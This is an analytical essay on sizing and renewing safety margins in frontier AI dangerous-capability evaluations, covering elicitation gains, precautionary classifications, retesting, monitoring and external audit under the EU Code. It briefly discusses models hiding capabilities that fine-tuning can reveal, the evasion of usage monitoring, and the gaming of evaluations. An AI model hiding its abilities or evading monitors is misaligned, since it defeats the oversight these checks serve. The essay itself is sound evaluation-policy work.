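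The forecast, $g_2$, is the weakest part of the argument. A developer can support it by rerunning old models with current methods and by following public leaderboards to see what performance other people get from similar models. Goemans and colleagues recommend following leaderboards but admit that some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret. To allow for this, they suggest choosing "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds", so that an unexpected improvement doesn't produce a dangerous ability.

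That answer is circular if the developer uses it to justify the size of its margin. A threshold is sufficiently conservative when the margin below it is large enough, and the forecast was supposed to determine how large that is. The template shows where a margin belongs in a safety case, but a developer would still have to estimate its size from measurements like those in the previous sections.

Shah and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect no surprises. They assume general capabilities won't jump suddenly as long as inputs such as computing and research effort rise gradually. This assumption is plausible for training, but elicitation can produce a large gain from a tiny input, as the two settings did on ARC-AGI-3. That benchmark contains only puzzle games, but a dangerous task may be just as narrow.

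These difficulties get worse as models improve. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) expect early safety cases to rely on inability and later ones to rely on safeguards, because models will eventually cross the thresholds. A margin is therefore most useful while a model is far enough below the threshold that rough estimates of $g_1$ and $g_2$ suffice.

### Two versions of a justification

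The two paragraphs below are invented. Both describe the same model and use the 40-hour capability threshold and the forecasts from the worked example.

Weak version (invented):

> We tested the model extensively using state-of-the-art elicitation. It performed well below our level of concern for autonomous work. We believe this leaves a comfortable margin for future improvements in prompting and tools, and we will continue to monitor developments.

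Stronger version (invented):

> Our threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours. On 1 June we measured the model's time horizon at 5 hours (95% interval 3.5 to 7), using 50 million tokens per run, after six rounds of work on the scaffold and fine-tuning on 400 expert solutions. The last two rounds added less than 5%. From the remaining failures, we estimate that better use of current methods would add 0.3 doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.6. To estimate the gain from new methods, we reran four of our older models with techniques six months newer than the originals and gained 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.9 doublings. We therefore forecast that new methods will add 0.7 doublings by 1 December, with a standard deviation of 0.8. With measurement noise included, the 95% margin is a factor of 6.5, which gives an upper estimate of 32 hours. This claim expires on 1 December, or as soon as anyone measures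 a time horizon of more than 10 hours with the same weights.

The weak version would fit almost any model and result. A reader can't tell what "comfortable" means or what would prove the claim wrong.

The stronger version contains a serious mistake, which a reader can find because it gives the numbers. Four older models are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. A standard prediction interval that allows for the small sample (using Student's $t$ distribution) puts the 95% point for new methods alone at about 2.9 doublings instead of 2.0, which would take the model from 5 hours to 37. Adding even the median estimate of 0.3 doublings for current methods brings it to 45 hours, which is over the threshold. The developer would have to rerun more old models, shorten the period, or treat the model as having reached the threshold.

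The paragraph also assumes that the danger begins at 40 hours and that the tasks measure the right skill. A full safety case would justify both assumptions elsewhere, with the threat model and the human baselines.

### Classifying a model as a precaution

Developers have mostly avoided this kind of calculation and used precautionary classification instead. When they can no longer argue that a model is below a threshold, they treat it as having reached the threshold and apply the safeguards, without having to show that the model is dangerous.

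In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 safeguards because, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave the help described in its level 3 threshold. Anthropic had tested how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, brought in experts to probe it, and given it virology tasks and a DNA screening test.

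OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It had announced stronger safeguards in June because its models were approaching that threshold. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI didn't claim to have definitive evidence that either model had reached its threshold. In a later post, it still described GPT-5.3-Codex as a model "we treated as High".

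GPT-6 Astra is the most informative case because OpenAI later reached a firmer conclusion. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites expert views and internal evaluations from "the past few days", but gives no scores. It says the company reached its conclusion the night before. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

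OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September, Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, a browser component. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it took over a computer through a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

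The precaution came 25 days before the firm finding, and OpenAI used the time to strengthen its safeguards. The September evidence is strong, but OpenAI's account describes one browser and one operating system, and the threshold refers to "many" systems. The company must have relied on its judgement that success on these would carry over to others, which seems reasonable.

We can't use the 25 days to measure gains from elicitation. OpenAI ran more tests and kept developing the model during that time, and it didn't report how much of the change came from better elicitation. It also didn't specify in August whether "cannot rule out" referred only to what Astra could do then or also to what later methods might elicit.

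### A finding that the threshold was not reached

Three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reached the opposite kind of conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats Opus 5.5 as able to give serious help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic based the CB-2 finding mainly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model.

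The summary includes no allowance for later elicitation. Its "temporarily wider safety margin" refers to how readily the cyber safeguards block requests. The Mythos 5.1 card gives more of Anthropic's reasoning about novel weapons. It lists weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, badly calibrated technical claims and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch, but it also doesn't estimate how much better elicitation might reduce these weaknesses.

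Some of these weaknesses look easier to fix than others. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 gave over-optimistic plans but revised them readily when challenged. A scaffold in which a second model challenges every plan might remove some of those errors, although the second model would have to identify which points to challenge. Anthropic reports that it is working on remedies. The lack of new ideas looks more like a real limit, because the model kept converging on the same design whatever the prompt. A justification with a margin would separate the weaknesses that look fixable from those that look like real limits, much as METR sorts failed runs.

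The evidence was also mixed. No expert rated the model as equal to a world-leading specialist. But in one exercise, teams had 16 hours with the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and the graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists'. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that the model was not far from the threshold, but it doesn't show that the model had crossed it, because the exercise concerned defence, involved only five teams and left the specialists slightly ahead on average.

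Anthropic had been less sure since June. *Claude Fable 5*, its system card for Mythos 5 and a version with more safeguards, calls the finding on novel weapons "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. Mythos 5.1 then showed modest gains over Mythos 5, and Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, noticed similar reasoning for another model in the series and thought it made sense. The reasoning works for a single comparison, but small gains accumulate over several models. If each of five models gained 0.4 doublings on the one before, each gain would look modest, but together they would shrink the margin by a factor of four. To prevent this, a developer would have to compare each model with the threshold as well as with its predecessor.

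Evaluations that rely on panels of experts are hard to repeat often. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the Mythos 5.1 finding, points out that the finding depends on human-intensive evaluations. Anthropic can't easily reconvene a panel every time someone publishes a better scaffold.

In its favour, Anthropic acted without waiting for the threshold. It applied expanded safeguards to dual-use biology research in Mythos 5.1 and kept expanded biological safeguards on Opus 5.5. In effect, it was acting at an alert level, though it didn't specify one.

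### Precaution or a number

The case for precautionary classification starts from an "evidence dilemma" described by Shah and colleagues, in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would cause them. A developer that waited until it could calculate a reliable margin might wait too long. Goemans and colleagues defend qualitative risk thresholds for a similar reason, since a number would make them look more rigorous than current methods can support. With Astra, OpenAI acted within a day of reaching its conclusion, without having to settle on a forecast of later gains.

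The case against "cannot rule out" is that the phrase still depends on a probability but leaves it unstated. In the worked example, a model measured at 4 hours has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold with later elicitation, and a model measured at 10 hours has a 16% chance. One developer might consider 1% too high to rule the danger out, while another might accept anything below 16%. Both could call themselves precautionary, although the first would act at 4 hours and the second at 10.

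The choice may also depend on which safeguards are ready. Anthropic writes that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant safeguards are already in place. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means a developer will be most tempted to put off precaution when its safeguards aren't ready. Outsiders can learn from a precautionary classification which safeguards a model has, but not how close the model was to the threshold or how much margin the developer left for later elicitation gains.

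I think the objection is right about the hidden number, but that isn't a reason for developers to give up precautionary classification. A developer can keep acting on uncertainty and also publish the probability it would accept before ruling a threshold out, the period that probability covers, and the elicitation gain it assumed. The figures would be rough, but others could compare them across models and notice if the developer became less cautious.

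## Keeping the margin valid after the evaluation

A margin protects a developer only for the period it was sized for. In the worked example, a model measured at 5 hours has about a 2% chance of passing the 40-hour capability threshold within six months. If nobody retests the model and elicitation keeps improving at the same pace, the chance rises to 15% after twelve months, 35% after eighteen and 52% after two years, even though the weights don't change.

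A new test replaces part of the forecast with a measurement, but the developer still needs a margin for the period before the next test. If new methods add the median 0.7 doublings in six months and the developer adopts them all, a model measured at 5 hours in June will measure about 8 hours in December, above the alert level of 6.4. This developer should therefore expect the model to fail its next test, even though it has just passed, and can use the six months to prepare stronger safeguards.

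At that pace, a model with a measured horizon of $s$ hours reaches an alert level of $A$ hours after about

$$\frac{6}{0.7}\,\log_2\frac{A}{s} \text{ months}.$$

With $A$ at 6.4 hours, a model measured at 1 hour has almost two years before it needs retesting, one measured at 2.5 hours has about a year, and one measured at 5 hours has three months. Retesting all models at the same interval will therefore be too late for some or more frequent than necessary for others.

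### Renewing the margin

A developer can keep a margin valid with a simple routine:

1. When it approves the margin, it sets a date for the next test, early enough to leave time for testing and new safeguards before the margin runs out. It also lists events that would bring the test forward, such as an outsider getting a much higher score from the same weights, a large fall in the price of tokens, or a new product feature that lets users fine-tune the model.
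2. It records the best elicitation it used, including the prompts, scaffold and token budget, and the known techniques it left out.
3. At the next test, it runs the same tasks with both the old setup and the best new one. If the score with the old setup has changed by more than chance would explain, something other than elicitation has probably changed, such as the tasks or the way the company runs the model.
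4. If the new score is above the alert level, it either shortens the period the margin has to cover or adds safeguards.

The list of omitted techniques is easy to neglect. In its 2024 self-review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations lacked basic methods such as chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N, where it writes several answers and submits the best one. Anthropic then began tracking such gaps systematically.

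A record like this also improves the forecast. Davidson and colleagues suspect that best-of-N and majority voting are one-time gains, because methods for choosing among a model's answers may not get much better. They see more room for improvement in tools, agent scaffolds and training data. The developer can leave the gain from best-of-N out of its forecast if the first test already used it. If the test didn't, anyone who tries best-of-N may get that gain immediately.

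Shortening the period helps only for a while. With a three-month period, the alert level is 10 hours, so the model measured at 8 hours in December passes. At the median pace, it will reach 10 hours by March. After that, the developer needs better safeguards or evidence that elicitation has slowed.

### How often to re-test

Anthropic's 2023 policy required a test after every fourfold increase in a model's effective compute. It also required one every three months, to catch elicitation gains from better fine-tuning and tools.

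A year later, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had used the extra days to refine its elicitation, and it extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

The reason is plausible. In the worked example, going from six months to three reduces the required margin by about 0.64 doublings, a factor of 1.6. If the shorter schedule makes evaluators miss that much ability, it gives no extra protection. Evaluators could easily miss that much, since AISI found a sevenfold difference from the token budget alone. But a developer could run a thorough test every six months and a short check of new public methods in between.

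The new rule was also looser than "every six months" suggests. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a model's effective compute had grown fourfold or six months' worth of new elicitation methods had accumulated. Either would require a full assessment. Since the rule did not define "routinely", the assessment could start well after the six months were over. The staff member in charge of the policy could order one earlier, but the rule did not require this if elicitation suddenly improved.

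Critics who commented on Anthropic's announcement of the 2024 policy worried more about what would follow a test. One objected that a test score had triggered the response under the first policy, while the new one relied on the judgement of company leaders with strong incentives to deploy. After another reader pointed out that the first policy hadn't fully specified its tests either, the critic withdrew part of the complaint but still considered the new triggers weaker. This matters for a margin because a re-test protects people only if some results would force the developer to act.

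Anthropic has since moved to regular reports. Under version 3.0 of the policy, according to GovAI, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models, and internal ones if Anthropic decides they pose significant additional risks. Version 3.3 refined how Anthropic updates its assessment of an individual model between reports. In version 3.4, Anthropic describes the reports as covering its models' safety "at the time of publication". The reports could renew a margin if Anthropic re-tests its older models with current methods each time, but not if it reuses old scores.

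Google DeepMind's two remedies for an inadequate buffer, testing more often and moving the alert threshold, have different effects on models already in use. If elicitation in the worked example started to improve twice as fast, the developer could keep its alert level at 6.4 hours by halving the period, which includes its response time, from six months to three. If it kept the six-month period, it would have to lower the alert level to 2.9 hours, and a deployed model that had passed at 5 hours would immediately exceed it. Testing more often avoids this, but only if the developer can also put safeguards in place more quickly.

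### What monitoring can replace

A developer that serves a model through its own interface can respond to a new elicitation method before the next scheduled test. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers analyse what users send and what the model returns, then block risky enhancements by restricting features or limiting how often people can use the model. They think this could reduce the margin and the need to try every enhancement during testing.

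A usage limit can keep an attacker from using 50 million tokens on one task, and so remove the gain from a budget that large. Switching off a tool or a fine-tuning service removes the gains that depend on it. The developer can use monitoring to learn when these measures are needed, but monitoring adds no protection by itself.

In 2024 Anthropic planned a monitoring system to catch misuse and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). A small, cheap model would scan traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one for detailed analysis. A developer could use a similar system to look for better elicitation, for example by flagging users who regularly get the model to complete tasks it failed in testing.

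The worked example shows roughly how much margin this might save. Suppose the developer can notice a new method and block it within two months, so the margin has to cover two months of new methods instead of six. If monitoring always works, the required factor falls from 6.3 to 3.4 and the alert level rises from 6.4 hours to almost 12. If monitoring misses half the cases, the alert level rises only to about 8 hours.

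Even that may be optimistic, because it assumes monitoring is equally likely to catch large and small gains. The people with the best methods may also be the best at hiding them, for instance by spreading their work over many accounts. They can also keep most of their system out of view. In the experiment by Riegler and colleagues, much of the ability came from a pipeline of tools around a small model. A company serving such a model would see the requests, but not necessarily the tools that checked and combined the answers.

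Fine-tuning is another weak point. In 2023, Anthropic planned to filter the data for harmful content if it offered automated fine-tuning, and to test whether the tuned model had kept its harmlessness training. Such a filter might stop someone from training a model on weapon designs, but it would probably let through excellent, harmless programming examples, even though these might also make the model better at hacking.

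A developer may also serve its model through other companies. Anthropic's 2023 policy required contracts binding them to the same or similar safety measures. Without such terms, the developer could claim a smaller margin only for the traffic it can monitor itself.

### When the weights leave the developer's control

None of these measures works on a copy of the weights that someone else holds. The developer can re-test its own copy and warn others if the score has risen, but it can't add safeguards to their copies. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier proposals to offer risky models only through an interface, because a developer can reverse that decision.

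Anthropic's 2023 policy treated releasing a model's weights as a form of deployment, so the model had to withstand the same expert misuse attempts as in any other deployment. It warned that this might be difficult or impossible for a level 3 model if users could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. The policy also cited later improvements in elicitation as a reason to protect models from theft. Anthropic thought a stolen level 3 model probably couldn't survive and spread by itself, but saw a small risk that new post-training methods would make this possible, because it was hard to estimate how much they might improve the model's capabilities.

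Since a developer can't correct the margin after an open release, it should gather better evidence beforehand by serving the model through an interface for six months or a year and measuring how much elicitation improves. The case for release is stronger if the gains stay small, and the developer still controls the weights if they turn out to be large. Waiting means losing some of the benefits of an open model, and elicitation could still improve suddenly after release.

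### Under-elicitation found after deployment

Even with regular tests, a developer may learn that a model it has deployed is more capable than its evaluation showed. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a deployed model turned out to have been "under-elicited" and could pass the evaluations for the next safety level, the company would stop deploying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. If it found an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly, then investigate what had gone wrong and change its policy.

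Because of the safety buffer, Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw the model completely. The evaluations were meant to trigger slightly below the dangerous level, so a model that triggered them late might still be below that level. A finished model also had a larger margin than one in training, because it didn't need the part of the buffer reserved for training between tests.

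The argument works only if the new result is close to the alert level. Finding one missed method makes it more likely that the evaluators missed others, so the developer should widen its estimate of the remaining gap before deciding that the buffer is intact. Stopping new sales does little if a dangerous user is already a customer, so reviewing existing uses is the more important part of the clause.

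Version 2.2 of the policy was less specific. It said that if a model needed level 3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. A reader commenting on Anthropic's 2024 announcement took this provision to cover models that the company had wrongly judged to be below a threshold. The reader worried that interim measures could continue more or less indefinitely, and noted that the earlier policy had at least required an investigation and a policy change.

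A mild real example of this problem is Anthropic's 2024 self-review, in which Anthropic found that its evaluations had left out some elicitation techniques. It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and wrote that its models were still "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. A wide margin is supposed to make such omissions harmless, but Anthropic judged the distance partly from those incomplete evaluations and did not estimate how much the missing techniques would have raised the scores.

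A larger surprise came in July 2026, when OpenAI found that two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games. These games are harmless, but if a test of hacking ability had used the same faulty setup, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the safeguards it had chosen based on the lower score were still enough.

### Changing the test after an alert

When a model reaches the alert level, the developer may suspect a flaw in the test is the cause. METR often favoured pausing to build a better test before paying for safeguards that might not be needed. It considered a month a reasonable pause for a deployment or a larger training run.

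METR also warned that developers might be under intense pressure to construct new tests that "produce the desired result", and would have ample opportunity to do so. Even an honest developer can bias the results if it looks for faults only in tests with alarming results, because it will correct scores that are too high and leave the ones that are too low.

The problem gets worse if the developer can repeat the test. Suppose a model is above the alert level, and each test has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the tests are independent and the developer stops at the first favourable result, the chance of clearing the model within three tests is 49%.

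Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company replace a test if it found that the test was overly conservative, with a buffer of more than 6x, and confirmed that the model was not close to the next level of risk. Before training could continue, the company had to build new evaluations and update the policy with its board's approval. These steps made it harder to change a test quietly. But Anthropic later admitted that it couldn't predict its buffer with confidence, so it would have had trouble showing that a test's buffer exceeded 6x. The critic of the 2024 policy had a similar objection to the original clause, arguing that it let Anthropic "retroactively declare red lines green".

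METR's scoring method gives each level of task length a fixed weight, so adding easy or hard tasks isn't expected to change the overall score. This keeps a developer from gaming the result by changing the mix of task lengths, and it means the developer doesn't have to move the threshold whenever it improves the test. The developer could still game the result by picking tasks within a level that its model happens to be bad at.

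A developer could limit that too by setting the rules before it runs the new test. It would keep the alert in force until then, write down which score would lift it, and also run the new test on several older models. If they all score much lower than they did on the old test, the new one is probably harder, and the developer has to recalibrate the alert level before using it to clear any model. It should then publish the results of both tests and of any other versions it tried and dropped. METR also wanted independent experts to examine the new tests and their results, because the developer would otherwise be judging its own reasons for rejecting the old ones.

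## Checking a margin from outside the developer

A developer that sets its own margin also decides which tests to run, how much effort to put into elicitation and what to publish. An outsider's access determines how many of those choices they can check. Most outsiders have only the published documents. A reviewer may also get the test transcripts, and a few evaluators can run the model or fine-tune it.

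### Public documents

An auditor can recalculate a margin if the developer has published the capability threshold, the alert level, the elicitation methods, the allowance for later gains and the period that allowance covers. None of the policies compared earlier contains all five.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is how a developer accounts for post-training enhancements in its capability assessments. The table shows the scores on this criterion alongside those on three related ones.

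| Developer | Allowance for post-training enhancements | Elicitation matches likely attackers | Fixed testing schedule | Outsiders repeat the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 25% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
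| Amazon | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic received its 50% because it explicitly took widely accessible enhancements into account when judging what a model could do. Microsoft received the same score for promising to re-evaluate models at least every six months, partly to assess progress in fine-tuning and tools. A score of 25% means that a policy covers the subject only partly and with few details, so a policy that mentions a safety buffer without explaining its size is unlikely to score higher.

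An auditor can learn almost nothing about margins from the overall scores. This criterion makes up 15% of a group that is itself 5% of the total, so going from 0% to 100% on it would raise a developer's overall score by only 0.75 percentage points. G42 came third overall with 24% but scored 0% on this criterion, while Microsoft scored 18% overall and tied for the highest mark on it.

Stelling and colleagues graded developers' commitments, not whether or how well developers carried them out. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A developer may also do more than it publishes. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

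Ten of the twelve also scored 10% or less for monitoring changes in the outside world, such as a fall in the cost of elicitation. This is a serious gap, because cheaper elicitation can use up a safety margin even if the model doesn't change.

Developers' reports on individual models contain more detail about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the public record for eight models with the elicitation that the European Code requires. It lists methods for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the entry for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba is "Not Mentioned".

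Even the three fuller entries leave gaps. OpenAI used custom post-trained versions of GPT-5, including some that rarely refuse, but did not say in which tests. It also counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 tries, while Google DeepMind allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 tries. A model that succeeds on 2% of independent tries has a 22% chance of at least one success in 12 tries and a 64% chance in 50. An auditor who ignored the number of tries could mistake the effect of extra tries for a difference between models.

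An auditor who sees only documents can find that a margin is missing, vague or miscalculated, but can't confirm that it is wide enough, because that depends on how well the developer elicited the model.

### Test transcripts

A reviewer can see from transcripts how the model failed. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, the evaluator summarizes every failed run. A third party then checks that no spurious failures are still counted and that the evaluator properly tried to fix the other main causes of failure on the practice tasks.

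METR also lists warning signs that a reviewer can look for without knowing much about the subject of the test:

- The model fails many easy tasks. Success should fall from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest, so a low rate at the easy end suggests poor elicitation.
- The model occasionally succeeds on very hard tasks, which may mean that a lucky guess is enough.
- Repeated runs of the same task give wildly different scores, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The task may be ambiguous, or the scaffold may be crashing.
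- The model does much better on the practice tasks than on the final test. The evaluator may have fitted the elicitation too closely to the practice tasks.
- The score drops after the evaluator excludes or repeats some runs. METR treats a significant drop as evidence of gaming.

The last sign is the easiest to check with numbers. Suppose 80 of 200 runs succeed, and the developer then discards 40 runs for technical faults. If 30 of the discarded runs were successes, the score falls from 40% to 31%. A technical fault should make a run more likely to fail, so the reviewer should ask why so many of the discarded runs succeeded.

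A reviewer also needs enough transcripts. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers dangerous capabilities, a developer must give the regulator at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. In the earlier example, 30 of 200 runs were spurious failures. Five random transcripts would miss all 30 about 44% of the time, and twenty would miss them all about 3% of the time. The regulator can ask for a larger sample, and should do so whenever a developer's margin depends on spurious failures being rare.

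Transcripts can still mislead a careful reader if the harness deletes text that the model needed, as happened on ARC-AGI-3. A reviewer should ask for the exact text the model received and produced at each step. But transcripts can't show what the model would have done with a method that nobody tried.

### Use of the model

An auditor who can run the model can try some of those methods. This makes it possible to test one of the two declarations that METR asks evaluators to make at the end of an evaluation:

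- They know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and don't think another team is likely to beat their score significantly.
- They believe that any safety margin they calculated is sufficient, so that the projected ability won't significantly underestimate the true one.

The first statement is weakly worded, because an evaluator who has barely tried can honestly say they know of no easy improvement. "Dramatically" and "significantly" also need numbers. A stronger version would be: "We expect that another team with a month and $500,000 has less than a 10% chance of doubling the time horizon we measured."

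METR's proposed test is to have another team try to raise the score. Three published cases come close to this, although none started from a declaration. In the two discussed earlier, METR's work on GPT-4 added a statistically insignificant 8 points, and OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. In the third, which Riegler and colleagues cite, the same model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 computer terminal tasks, depending on the harness.

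If the 89 tasks were all equally long and the slope of the success curve were 1, raising the success rate from 20% to 80% would multiply the time horizon by 16. That would use up every margin in the worked example except the most extreme ones. But the bottom of the range comes from the worst publicly ranked harness, and a competent evaluator would start higher. The auditor needs to know where the developer's harness falls in that range.

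The numbers from the worked example show how to read such a result. The developer measured a model at 5 hours and estimated that better use of existing methods would add 0.3 doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Suppose a second team reaches 8 hours. That is above the alert level of 6.4 hours, so the developer has to act, but its estimate may still be right, since it implied a 26% chance of a gain at least that large. If the team reaches 16 hours, the estimate itself is in trouble, because it gave such a gain a chance of only about 1%. (Both figures ignore measurement noise, much of which cancels out if the two teams use the same tasks.)

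A failed attempt to beat the score is weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that an easy improvement exists, and that the second team would find it 60% of the time. If the team finds nothing, that chance falls only to 29%. The team's odds of finding an improvement depend on its resources, so the developer should publish how much time, money and computing it had.

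Access through the ordinary product may not be enough, because the model may refuse dangerous tasks. Developers that sign the Code agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This includes access to the model's reasoning where available. Developers also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

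Those protections matter because developers' policies lack them. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies 0% on whether they commit to not interfering with outside findings. If a developer can suppress a report, the public may hear only about the outside teams that failed to beat the developer's score.

### Fine-tuning access

An auditor with fine-tuning access can train the model on good examples of the task and compare its new score with the developer's best score. This helps show how much further training could improve performance, which running the model alone doesn't. The same training can reveal ability that the model is hiding, as it did in experiments by Jang and colleagues.

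An auditor's options depend on the type of access. A developer's fine-tuning service may filter the training data or limit the training methods. An auditor with the weights can choose the training method and also use the random-noise check from the same experiments.

The Code says evaluation teams, including independent ones, should get access to the model's internal activations and gradients "as appropriate", along with enough computing and engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that lower the score. A team needs gradients to train a model, but the Code does not guarantee them to every outside team, and it tells developers to consider the security risks of such access. It suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That is close to the month METR had in mind, but short for a team that also has to collect expert examples of a dangerous task.

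The auditor's own method needs checking too. A developer could extend METR's locked-model test by giving the auditor several copies of a model without revealing which it had locked. If the auditor fails to identify the locked copy, their failure to raise the real model's score is much weaker evidence.

Even with fine-tuning access, an auditor can't match every attacker. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the 1% limit in Anthropic's first policy would allow up to $10 million of post-training work, five times the $2 million price used earlier for a whole evaluation. An auditor also can't try methods that nobody has invented yet. The part of the margin that covers those methods is a forecast, which can really be tested only by waiting.

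### Comparing the forecast with the outcome

METR proposes checking the second declaration by measuring the model's performance later and comparing it with the projection. This needs little access if the developer publishes a forecast with a factor and a date, keeps the weights and the tasks, and lets an outside team rerun the test with the best methods available on that date.

The closest published example is probably METR's time horizon projection from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose 97.5th percentile for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR's three June results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ in how they score cheating. The lowest (11.3 hours) is within the projection, and the other two (71 hours and more than 270) are far above it. Extending the projection to June, at a doubling every four months, would raise its upper limit to about 19 hours and change none of these comparisons.

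So the outcome depends entirely on the scoring rule, which the forecaster needs to set in advance. The forecast was also about new models, so even a clear result would not have tested an allowance for elicitation, because that test requires the model's weights to stay fixed.

One result can't show whether a developer's margins are wide enough, because margins that cover 95% of cases will still fail in one case out of twenty. With ten models, the chance that none exceeds its margin is 60% if the true coverage is 95%, and 11% if it is only 80%. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95%, a developer would need 59 independent successes in a row, and no developer has that many models.

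An auditor can learn faster by comparing the gains with the developer's median forecasts. If the forecasts are unbiased, about half of the gains should exceed them, and the chance of five in a row doing so is 1 in 32. A developer with such a run has probably underestimated the gains. But if the same new scaffold improved all five models, they amount to little more than one observation.

### What the European Code requires

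The Code turns some of these checks into duties for the developers that sign it. The safety margin it requires has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties". The examples that follow include all of the main concerns of an elicitation margin:

- "capability improvements after the time of assessment"
- "under-elicitation of model evaluations"
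- "historical accuracy of similar assessments"

The last of these brings METR's second test into European regulation, since a developer can consider past accuracy only if someone has compared old assessments with what happened later. But the European Commission lists these only as examples and sets no minimum size, unit or period. METR (2025) also says only "appropriate safety margins" when it summarizes the evaluation rules in an example framework based on the Code.

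The developer must be more specific in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, including details of the margin, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe how the developer elicited the model's capabilities. The developer may redact this report only where national security law requires it.

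Two other provisions would help the AI Office check forecasts. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and must justify the estimate. The AI Office could record those estimates and see which developers regularly predict dates that are too late. Developers must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release. However, the required records don't include the model's weights, and without them nobody can rerun the old model.

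A developer must update the report for its most capable models on the market every six months, with exceptions. One exception applies if the model's capabilities haven't changed, but the Code is unclear about whether a better scaffold built by someone else counts as a change. Another clause probably covers such cases, because it requires an update if new developments suggest that the developer's assessment was materially inaccurate.

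A wider gap is that a developer needs no independent evaluation for a model it considers no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model". The comparison must itself include "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but any model released before the Code was published can serve as the reference, provided that the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model could therefore be exempted by comparison with an older one whose own margin nobody measured.

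According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Riegler and colleagues confirm that the powers are now in force. The Commission can request information, ask for access to a model to run its own evaluations, and restrict the model's availability if necessary.

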